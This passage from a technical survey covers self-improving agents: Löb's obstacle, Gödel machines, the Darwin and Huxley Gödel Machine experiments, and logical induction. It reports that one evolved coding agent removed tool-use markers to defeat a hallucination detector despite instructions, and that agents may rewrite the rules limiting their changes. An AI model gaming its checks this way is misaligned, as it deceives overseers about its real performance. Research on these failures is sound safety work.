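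The bound holds only on average over the observations that the agent might receive. On a particular run, the agent can lose everything much sooner. In another example, the first observation is α with probability ε(1 − γ), here one in a thousand, and otherwise β. After it, the agent chooses between action *a*, which makes the utility 1 at every later step, and action *b*, which makes it 0. Suppose the agent adopts a policy that chooses *a* after β and *b* after α. If α comes up, it loses 9 out of a possible 10 as valued from the start. On average this is a loss of 0.009, so the agent is still an ε-optimiser. (The paper swaps α and β at one point, but the sums work only this way round.)

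Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way because a perfect optimiser gives up no value by its own utility function. If that function is slightly wrong, the agent is still a perfect realistic agent by that function, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies, and every successor it adopts is the best one by the same function. At step 1,000 the function is no further from the truth than at step 1, and the largest possible loss from then on is the same. An ε-optimiser can give up ε of value as measured today, and the whole loss may fall in the distant future. Because the agent discounts that future heavily, a loss of 0.01 today is equivalent to a loss of 10 at step 67.

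An agent with all four imperfections can lose at most the sum of the four bounds. Tětek and colleagues show that when the discount factor γ is at least ½, some agent loses at least an eighth of that sum. A lower γ reduces the loss from errors in utility and belief, but it increases the loss from impatience and makes optimisation errors grow faster.

### Would a real agent decline like this?

The agent in the construction works perfectly until a fixed step and then stops forever, which is not how one would expect an imperfect optimiser to behave. Tětek and colleagues study the worst case to find out whether a designer can have a guarantee, which seems the right question for powerful systems. But although they have results on random errors in utility and belief, they have none on random errors in optimisation. They suspect that losses would grow similarly in a range of more realistic models,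 but leave this to future work.

A more basic reservation is that the theorem assumes near-optimality only at the first step. The construction does not require a rewrite. A fixed policy that chose action 1 for 66 steps and action 0 afterwards would be just as close to optimal at the start. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that cannot rewrite itself, which they assume stays within ε of the best at every step. That assumption is reasonable if the agent repeats the same slightly inaccurate calculation each time, whereas an agent that can rewrite itself may replace that calculation with a worse one. On this reading, the danger of self-modification is that a guarantee about the present agent does not carry over to its successors. If every successor were also within ε of the best in every situation, the loss would never exceed ε.

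The harm also falls entirely in a future that the agent has discounted. By its own standard at step 1, the agent in the construction has given up less than 0.01, so it has no reason to regret the plan. The loss matters to people who still depend on the agent at step 67, and to a designer who cares equally about all steps and added a discount factor only because planning far ahead took too much computing. Tětek and colleagues think this is the likely case. Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps, the same proof would give a bound of ε at every step, because a loss of δ at step 67 would also be a loss of δ at step 1. A designer who can avoid discounting would therefore also avoid the growth, though near the end of the run ε might be all the value left.

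The agent in the model also does not reason about its own errors. A person who knows she chooses badly when tired can put off a large decision until morning. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that understood its own limits would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent would make the same errors when reasoning about its errors. An agent that could judge its own reliability more accurately than the rest of its future might do better, but their results do not cover such an agent.

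### Rewriting the way one learns

An agent can also damage its ability to learn, as the agent that switches off exploration does. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when this happens. The agent in the paper learns from examples to sort cases into two classes, and it can change the family of functions from which it picks its prediction rule. It makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, which may depend on how well it fits its existing data.

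Wang and colleagues use a demanding definition of learning. A family of functions is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a nearly best function in it, with high probability, whatever process generates the examples. A classical result ties learnability to the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any labels on any number of points, the labels an agent has seen don't help it predict the ones it hasn't. Wang and colleagues apply this result to self-modification and show that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if all the families its rewrites could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because a family with a single function has a VC dimension of 0, but a large enough collection of such families can label any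 number of points in every way.

In one example, an agent predicts a plus or a minus from a number between −1 and 1, using the sign of a polynomial. Switching to a different training method only changes how the agent searches for a good polynomial. Raising the maximum degree by one enlarges the family of polynomials it can choose from and increases the VC dimension by one. A higher degree never fits the existing data worse, so each increase can look like an improvement. If the agent's utility keeps rewarding increases and nothing limits the degree, the learning guarantee eventually disappears, but a fixed maximum degree preserves it.

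The proof that utility-raising changes can destroy learnability assumes an agent whose utility includes a bonus for capacity itself, which narrows the result considerably. An agent that cared only about fit would stop modifying itself once it fitted its current data perfectly, because it changes only for a strict gain, although new data could lead it to start again. Learnability here is also a worst-case guarantee, like that of Tětek and colleagues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often works far better than such guarantees predict, so an agent that has lost the guarantee may still learn well in practice.

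They propose a rule with two conditions for accepting a change. The new family must lie inside a reference family of limited capacity that the designer fixed in advance. The new prediction rule must also have a lower error than the old one on separate test data, by at least 2v + τ, where v is the largest possible gap between test error and true error for any function in the reference family, and τ is the improvement that the designer requires. The test may understate the new prediction rule's error by up to v and overstate the old one's by up to v, so a margin of 2v + τ means the true error has fallen by at least τ. With high probability, this holds for every accepted change, however many there are. It also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best attainable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

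Under this rule the agent cannot decline step by step, as the ε-optimiser can. This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. All the data must come independently from one fixed source that the agent's changes do not affect, and the agent must not weaken the rule. An agent that wants a change the rule forbids has a reason to rewrite the rule first, and a second rule to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully solve this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on their framework. It argues that an agent that controls what it can represent, how it updates or which changes it accepts may keep performing well in the short term while becoming less and less responsive to later correction.

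Even a rule that nobody tampers with can fail if it measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of updates in which a test score rises every time and true performance falls every time. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the test counts a task as solved only if the program finishes within a time limit. The original program solves all ten but too slowly, so it scores 0. The first update solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth, so the score rises to 1 while the number of tasks the program can solve falls to nine. Each further update makes one more task fast and loses the ability to solve another. After five updates, the score is 5 and the program can solve only five tasks.

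This does not contradict the result that the loss from errors of utility has a fixed maximum, because the error here is enormous from the start, with the test giving 0 to a program that solves everything. Whether the updates do any harm depends on what late answers are worth. For the letter sorter, an answer after the next letter has arrived is worth nothing, so the timed score would be the true one and every update would be an improvement. Where late answers have value, Moser and colleagues suggest using the short time limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the program could decline if the source of the updates adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

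## Can an agent prove, or only test, that a successor is better?

An imperfect agent could protect itself from bad rewrites by making only those it has proved will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. Nobody has built a practical version, because useful proofs are hard to find and a theorem of logic limits what a program can prove about successors that reason as it does. The self-modifying programs researchers have built in recent years test their successors instead.

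### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary method for the problem at hand. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, the utility function, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. At each step the searcher can only add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to what it has already derived, so it cannot produce an invalid proof.

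The searcher also produces candidate rewrites, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher itself. For each candidate it looks for a proof that

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t),

where u is the expected utility of the rest of the machine's life. If it finds a proof before time t, the machine runs the candidate. The statement has to mention a time because checking and switching take time too, and a rewrite that was worth making a minute ago may no longer be.

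Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal". The argument depends on the current code continuing to search if it is kept, so the value of keeping it includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose a candidate would add 5 to the machine's utility, but another hour of searching would reduce utility by 1 and find a rewrite that adds 8. Keeping the current code is then worth 7, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove that switching now is better. A machine that compared the candidate only with its present performance would switch and gain only 5.

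The same comparison covers everything the rewritten machine does afterwards, including later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no second program to supervise the searcher and no third to supervise the second. In principle, this ends the regress of deciding how to decide, although the designer still has to choose the first searcher.

The machine's choice is "globally optimal" only relative to the axioms and searcher it started with, and a machine with a poor searcher may make its first rewrite very late or never. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. Consistent axioms can misdescribe the environment, in which case a rewrite could be ruinous even with a valid proof.

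### Why useful proofs are scarce

Some improvements are easy to prove. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes only a moment to make, the machine can prove it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either option. Schmidhuber also imagines a robot with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and work out the details later.

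Other improvements have no proof at all. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms covers arithmetic and a computer could list them, some true statements can't be proved from them. A Gödel machine ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that this theorem concerns infinite classes of cases, while a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events. That seems right, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a proof.

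The proof searcher Schmidhuber proposes tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. The searcher may therefore need about 10²⁰ steps for each step of this program, which is more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. As with asymptotic bounded optimality, the method is optimal only up to a constant factor, and a bounded agent can't ignore a factor this large. The agent might eventually switch to a faster searcher, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the switch.

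The value of a realistic rewrite also tends to depend on facts that nobody can state as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a programming assistant built on a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained, and a tool that works well in one setting may confuse the assistant in another. Schmidhuber argues that if no proof of an improvement exists, people cannot do much about it either. But people often adopt unproven changes because they seem to work, and benefit from them.

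### Approving a successor one cannot predict

Under the Vingean principle, an agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular choices. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what someone much cleverer would do. If an agent could work out all its successor's choices beforehand, it would have little need for the successor's extra computing power. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not have approved their program move by move.

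An agent that insists on proof must therefore prove that whatever its successor does will serve the goal. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that such an agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same standard of proof as its builder, even though this looks like the easiest case.

Suppose a program controls a greenhouse and must never let the plants freeze. It acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, using a theory T that consists of arithmetic and a description of the greenhouse. It is considering handing control to a faster program that follows the same rule. To approve the handover, it would have to reason as follows.

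1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The builder does not know which actions the successor will take, so it cannot check them one by one.
3. It needs a general principle instead: for every action b, if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
4. The builder accepts only what T proves, so T must prove this principle about itself.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes step 4 impossible for any consistent T. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. So if T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that opening all the vents during a January frost is safe. But T also proves from its description of the greenhouse that this is not safe, so it would contradict itself.

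The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". If T proved L, it would also prove "T proves L", and S would follow from the two. This reasoning also works inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Suppose that T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Combining the two gives "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L and, by the first step, also proves S.

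The obstacle would remain even if T contained no mistakes. The greenhouse program may be right to rely on T and still be unable to prove this within T. It cannot even prove that keeping its own rule is safe, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it has not yet found. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new program will do in response to later proofs. Doubling the speed of a subroutine is easier to justify because the new code does the same things sooner. Accepting only short proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

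A designer could add an exception that lets the program approve any successor that acts on proofs in T. But the program would then hand over control without having shown that this serves its goal. The exception would also cover only the kinds of successor the designer had thought of.

### Weaker theories, countdowns and probabilities

A builder can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be the original theory. T₁ consists of T₀ and, for every sentence S, the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S". T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because the principle it needs in step 3 is an axiom of T₅. Löb's theorem does not apply, since T₅ has no such axiom about itself.

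But that successor can only approve one that uses T₃, and after five handovers the program in charge uses T₀ and can approve no further successors of this kind. The decline may hardly matter for ordinary questions about the greenhouse, which T₀ can usually answer. The designer can allow a hundred handovers by starting with T₁₀₀, or continue the series through the infinite ordinals. Starting at an infinite level lets the program decide later how many handovers to allow, but the number is still finite because any descending series of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

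Another partial remedy, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a number κ whose value it does not specify. The greenhouse program acts when it has proved that the plants will survive for the next κ steps. By one of the theory's axioms, if κ is above zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the handover takes one step, during which the plants are safe. The successor will act only if it has proved that the plants will survive for κ more steps, so the builder can conclude that they will survive for κ − 1 more. Adding the handover step gives the κ steps of survival that the builder had to prove.

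Someone reasoning from outside the program can see that this works for every value of κ and that the plants therefore never freeze, but the program itself cannot draw that conclusion. The method suits goals that must hold at every step better than tasks that the program must complete at some unspecified time. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a later version that uses infinite ordinals. Some limit on trust may be desirable in any case. If a program had to water the plants once, on any day, and trusted its successors completely, it could prove every morning that a later version would do it, and so would never water them.

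Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem rules out a proof that T is always right, but an agent could assign a 99.9% probability to T always being right and approve the successor because its expected utility is high. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. They try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility.

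### Testing programs and keeping them all

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a single programming assistant made of ordinary code around a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistant can run commands and edit files, including those that contain its own code, but the language model doesn't change.

The system keeps an archive of programs and repeatedly picks some of them to modify. A program that solves a share α of its test tasks, and already has n children that can still edit code, gets the weight

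w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Any program with less than a perfect score is eligible, and its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible programs. A program that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system picks it almost three times as often. The original program, with a score of 20% and one working child, would have a weight of 0.02, so the system could still pick it.

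A separate language model then reads the record of a task that the chosen program failed and suggests one general improvement. The program writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and the system tests this child on ten tasks. If the child can still edit code, the system tests it on 50 more, and the strongest programs are tested on 200 in total on the harder of the two task sets. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children met this condition. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system can make a rewrite without first establishing that it is an improvement, because a bad child does not replace its parent.

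Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, with hidden tests to check whether a program has resolved them. Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
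| Original program | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original program makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working program | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most. Without it, one poor rewrite held back all the later ones. The best program on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a rule of accepting only improvements would have rejected both. Letting the programs modify themselves mattered less, since 19 of the 30 points of improvement were still achieved when the original program made all the modifications. The full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench Verified, while the versions with a fixed modifier or no archive cost about $10,000 each, so part of its lead may come from the extra computing.

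The scores on Polyglot come from only 50 tasks. On the complete set, the best program solved 30.7% instead of 38.0%, while the original program's score barely changed. Such a drop is likely when the best of many programs is chosen on a small test, because the winner will usually have been lucky as well as good. Most of the improvement was still real. The best program from SWE-bench Verified had not been run on Polyglot before, and it solved 28.9% of the tasks, against 14.2% for the original.

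The results with other language models are mixed. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench program solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original solved 19.0%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot program with two Claude models, it beat the original by little more than one percentage point. Some of the changes may have mainly made up for weaknesses in the model used during the search.

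### Judging a program by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a program that is better at ordinary coding tasks is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each program's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin system's runs, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot, with programs that had taken more tests weighted more heavily. A high-scoring program can have descendants that never improve, and the best program can descend from a weaker one.

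They propose to rate a program by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. A program's clade metaproductivity is the expected performance of the program that the system would finally select from its clade when the budget runs out:

CMP(a) = E[U(the program finally selected from the clade of a)].

This quantity concerns the future, so the system has to estimate it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine divides the number of tests passed so far in the whole clade by the number taken. Suppose program A has passed 5 tests out of 10, and its two children have passed 3 and 2 out of 10. The estimate for A is 10/30, or 33%. Program B has passed only 4 out of 10, but its two children have passed 6 and 8 out of 10, so its estimate is 18/30, or 60%. The system will usually prefer to modify B.

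At each step the system either creates a new program or tests an existing one. It creates a program whenever it has at most N^0.6 programs, where N is the number of tests so far, so after 800 tests it has about 55 programs. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each program from a range of plausible values for its clade's success rate, and modifies the program with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes the highest by chance. To choose a program to test, the system makes similar draws based on each program's own results. The draws vary less as the budget runs down. Unlike the Darwin system, it therefore doesn't run a long series of tests on a program that keeps failing.

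Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a machine given the true clade metaproductivity of every program would make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem applies to a machine that repeatedly modifies a parent program, then keeps either the parent or the child. It assumes that only the final program's performance counts, that the machine can repeat tests under the same conditions, that every modification uses one unit of a known budget, and that proofs use none of it. Once the machine chooses a program, it can reach only programs in that program's clade, so clade metaproductivity equals the expected final result of choosing that program. A Gödel machine makes the choice for which it can prove that this result is better.

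Under the theorem, then, a machine that knew how well each choice would turn out could choose as well as one that proved it. The theorem does not apply to a system that only has estimates, and it assumes that proofs use no resources, which leaves out the main difficulty with Gödel machines. The estimate also averages past tests, while the quantity it estimates is defined by the best program still to come. In practice, the estimate predicted the best score among a program's descendants fairly well, with weighted correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. But it uses the results of other descendants, and a new program has none.

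In the main comparison, each system began with the same program and could run 800 tests. The Self-Improving Coding Agent always modifies the program with the best score so far. Times in the table are in hours of allocated processor time.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Time | Polyglot | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
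| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley system solved 34 of 60 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and the Darwin system solved 32. Chance alone typically moves a score on 60 tasks by about six percentage points, so this is very weak evidence that the Huxley system finds better programs. Its advantage in time is much larger, though some of that comes from running modifications and tests in parallel.

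A longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting program on 207 tasks from a related set that did not overlap with the first. It solved 83, against 72 for its ancestor and 82 for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, with the same language model. This is better evidence of real improvement over the ancestor, but the program practically tied with SWE-agent.

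The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) groups both machines with Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), programs improve by sharing experience. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin system, can change more of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and its performance improved in several fields. Zhang and colleagues had kept the archive and the choice of parents outside their programs' control, partly to save computing.

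### What a proof covers and what a test covers

A proof that a rewrite is safe covers every situation that fits the axioms, including ones nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the situations in its sample. If a new version of the greenhouse program makes a fatal mistake in one situation out of 10,000, it will pass a test of 60 random situations more than 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, it will make the mistake about once a day. Small failures that tests miss can also add up over many rewrites, as the growth of optimisation errors shows.

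The sample of test results can be biased. In the parallel version of the Huxley system, easy tasks finished sooner than hard ones, so a new program's successes tended to be counted before its failures. Wang and colleagues saw many programs pass their first ten tests and then do much worse, and it took more than 50 tests for the bias to almost disappear. The tests may also be wrong. OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026 after auditing its test cases. Faulty tests affect all the programs in a comparison, so they don't make the reported gains meaningless, but a search that runs for thousands of tests may partly select programs for what the tests happen to accept.

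A program can also raise its score without doing what the test is meant to measure. When its record of a conversation grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of commands it had never run. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin system to try to fix this. Their code added a special marker whenever the model really used a tool, and a detector counted an invention if the model's own text contained such a marker. One program actually reduced the inventions and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, which left the detector with nothing to find, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers had hidden the detector from the programs, and they report that such tricks were more common when it was not hidden.

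A proof would not have prevented this. If the designer of a Gödel machine had defined success as the absence of markers, the machine could have correctly proved that removing them raises its utility. Proof protects against mistakes about what a rewrite will do, but the designer still has to state the right goal. Both methods have this weakness, though an archive at least lets people find out afterwards which change caused the trouble. Zhang and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the code.

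Testing also requires a chance to try again. The Darwin and Huxley systems can reset a task and let a hundred bad programs fail on it, using up only computation. Schmidhuber notes that an agent with a single life cannot compare lifelong strategies this way, because trying one would use up its life. Such an agent has to rely on proofs, or on tests in a simulation that may differ from the world.

A bounded agent can use both proof and testing. Proof is most practical for narrow claims, for example that a faster subroutine gives the same answers as the old one, or that a rewrite leaves the code that records test results untouched. Requiring a proof of the second claim would have stopped the program that removed the markers. Tests can then help estimate whether the new version is more useful, which can rarely be proved from axioms. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that one part of the system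 should be able to evaluate and stop the rest, and should be impossible to modify.

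## How can an agent bet well on questions it cannot compute?

An agent sometimes has to act on a mathematical question that it can neither settle by proof nor test in time. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The only guidance from standard decision theory is to compute the digit and take the bet if it is 1, but computing it is probably beyond any computer.

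Most people would take the 0.6, and there is a good argument for doing so. Suppose the agent faced thousands of such choices about different remote digits and could not predict any of them. As far as anyone can tell, about half of the digits are 1, so always betting on the digit would earn about 0.5 per choice. The argument assumes that an agent with limited computing power cannot predict remote digits, which seems plausible, but nobody has proved it.

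An agent that treats the digit like a coin toss breaks the ordinary laws of probability, which require certainty about provable claims. A bookmaker who had computed the digit could also make a certain profit from an agent that offered even odds on it. In some classical arguments for probability theory, a rational agent never exposes itself to a certain loss, which would require it to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, require only that the agent withstand bookmakers whose own computing power is limited.

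### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that runs day by day. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a price between $0 and $1, and a share in it is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent sets the prices and must buy and sell at them, so they serve as its probabilities. A slow process adds proved theorems to a list, as a community of mathematicians might.

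A trader is a program that places orders each day, and its running time on day n can grow only as fast as some polynomial in n, such as n². Its shares are valued under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the theorems listed so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

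Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than about $5 and is certain to gain 50 cents a day from then on, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof, but neither φ nor ψ has one. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining possibility, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence. Prices there would measure whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true.

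Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm combines a growing number of traders from a list into one large trader. It scales down each trader's orders to keep that trader's losses within a budget, and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If any single trader could exploit these prices, the large trader could too, so no single trader can exploit them.

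Such prices always exist because the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which trading stops, but a trader that switches gradually must pass through a price at which it does neither.

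The criterion gives the expected result for remote digits of π. Let claim n state that a certain binary digit of π is 1, where the digit's position grows very quickly with n. Suppose that half of the claims are true, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of claims with a different proportion of truths. Then the price of claim n on day n approaches 50 cents. If it stayed at 60 cents, a trader could sell a share in each claim and gain an average of 10 cents per share. Similarly, the price of a claim that a remote decimal digit is 7 approaches 10 cents.

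All of this holds only in the limit. Somebody could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days does not give any trader unlimited profit. So the criterion guarantees nothing about the price on the day an agent has to bet. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how long to wait until its price is close to $1. Such a program would make it possible to find out whether any sentence has a proof by running the market for long enough, and no general procedure can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors come to trust their own later prices, but they describe their algorithm as impractical and note that it does not make decisions.

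### Estimates, promises and records

Oesterheld and colleagues report that a logical inductor fails as a decision-maker if it chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to its prices, because this method requires claims about what the agent would have received from options it did not take. An agent that underrates an option and therefore never takes it may never get the evidence to correct the mistake. Choosing at random now and then would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment cannot predict. They instead use only the rewards that the agent actually receives.

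In each round t of the model, the agent chooses one of a finite set of options and states an estimate e_t of its reward. It then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The agent has a set of advisers, which the paper calls hypotheses. Each adviser is a procedure that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward p_t for taking it. The set might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit.

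A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate. As the number of rounds T grows, the average

(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t)

must eventually stay below any positive number, however small.

The second condition is that the agent covers every adviser in the set. The agent rejects an adviser in round t if the adviser's promise is higher than the agent's estimate, p_t > e_t. A test set M for an adviser is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the adviser recommended. The adviser's record after T rounds is

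Σ (r_t − p_t), summed over the rounds in M up to T.

The agent covers an adviser if the agent rejects it in only finitely many rounds, or if the adviser's record, measured in the rounds where it is rejected, falls without limit. If an adviser promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5, its record falls by 0.3 at each test. After 100 tests the record is −30, and the agent may keep rejecting the adviser as long as further tests keep lowering the record.

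Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always betting on digits of π and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1, without learning when to bet. It could cover every adviser by always estimating 1, since no promise can be higher. Under both conditions, the agent must give a high estimate whenever a reliable adviser promises a high reward, and must then earn that much on average.

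If an agent ignores promises and just follows whichever adviser has brought the highest rewards, it can end up preferring the worse adviser. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with an agent that repeatedly picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One adviser always recommends the highest number. Another recommends the lowest number above ½ if there is one, and the highest number otherwise. If the agent happens to test the first adviser only on lists without any number above ½, and the second only on lists that have one, the second will look better. Promises keep this bias from doing harm, because the first adviser can promise exactly the highest number on each list and always deliver it, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

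### An auction for each decision

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build a BRIA. Their agent holds an auction among its advisers in every round. Each adviser's account starts at zero, and the adviser bids its promise or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

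For example, three advisers might promise 0.9, 1 and 0.6 and have balances of 2.9, 0.4 and 2. Their bids are then 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, so the first adviser wins. If the reward is only 0.5, the first adviser's balance falls by 0.4. After six such rounds it has 0.5 left and can no longer outbid the third adviser.

Every adviser also receives a small allowance, so that one with an empty account eventually gets another chance. In round n, adviser i might receive 1/(n × i²), once n is greater than i. Each adviser's total allowance grows without limit, but the amount the agent pays to all advisers per round shrinks towards zero. Over the first million rounds, the advisers receive a total of about 21.

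The accounts ensure that the agent meets both conditions. No balance falls below zero, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total of the allowances. Over a million rounds, the agent therefore overestimates by at most about 0.00002 per round. For coverage, the agent rejects an adviser only if the adviser's balance is smaller than its promise, and so below 1. If this keeps happening while the adviser's allowances grow without limit, the adviser must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

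Each adviser is in effect a subagent. It gets to make a decision when its promise is high and its balance is large enough to back the promise, and it loses influence when it fails to deliver. The agent does not need to prove anything about how an adviser works. Unlike an agent that rewrites itself, it never hands over control permanently, so a bad adviser can do only limited damage before others outbid it. An adviser that is excellent at one type of decision and useless at others can promise little outside its speciality, and the agent will then use it only where it is good.

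The agent needs slightly more computing power than its advisers. If each adviser's running time in round t is at most a constant multiple of g(t), the agent can run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q may grow as slowly as the designer likes. The factor q is needed because the agent must run more and more advisers over time. A designer can keep q small by admitting new advisers rarely, for instance in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but the agent may then take a very long time to first test a good adviser.

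Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the extra factor is unavoidable, except in special cases such as when the agent almost always estimates the maximum reward. If an agent needed no more time than its advisers, an adviser could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject this adviser without ever testing it.

### Remote digits and adversarial offers

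In the repeated version of the bet on π, the agent chooses in round t between the digit at position 2ᵗ and a certain reward x_t, which may vary from round to round. One adviser always recommends the certain reward and promises exactly x_t. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least x_t in every round.

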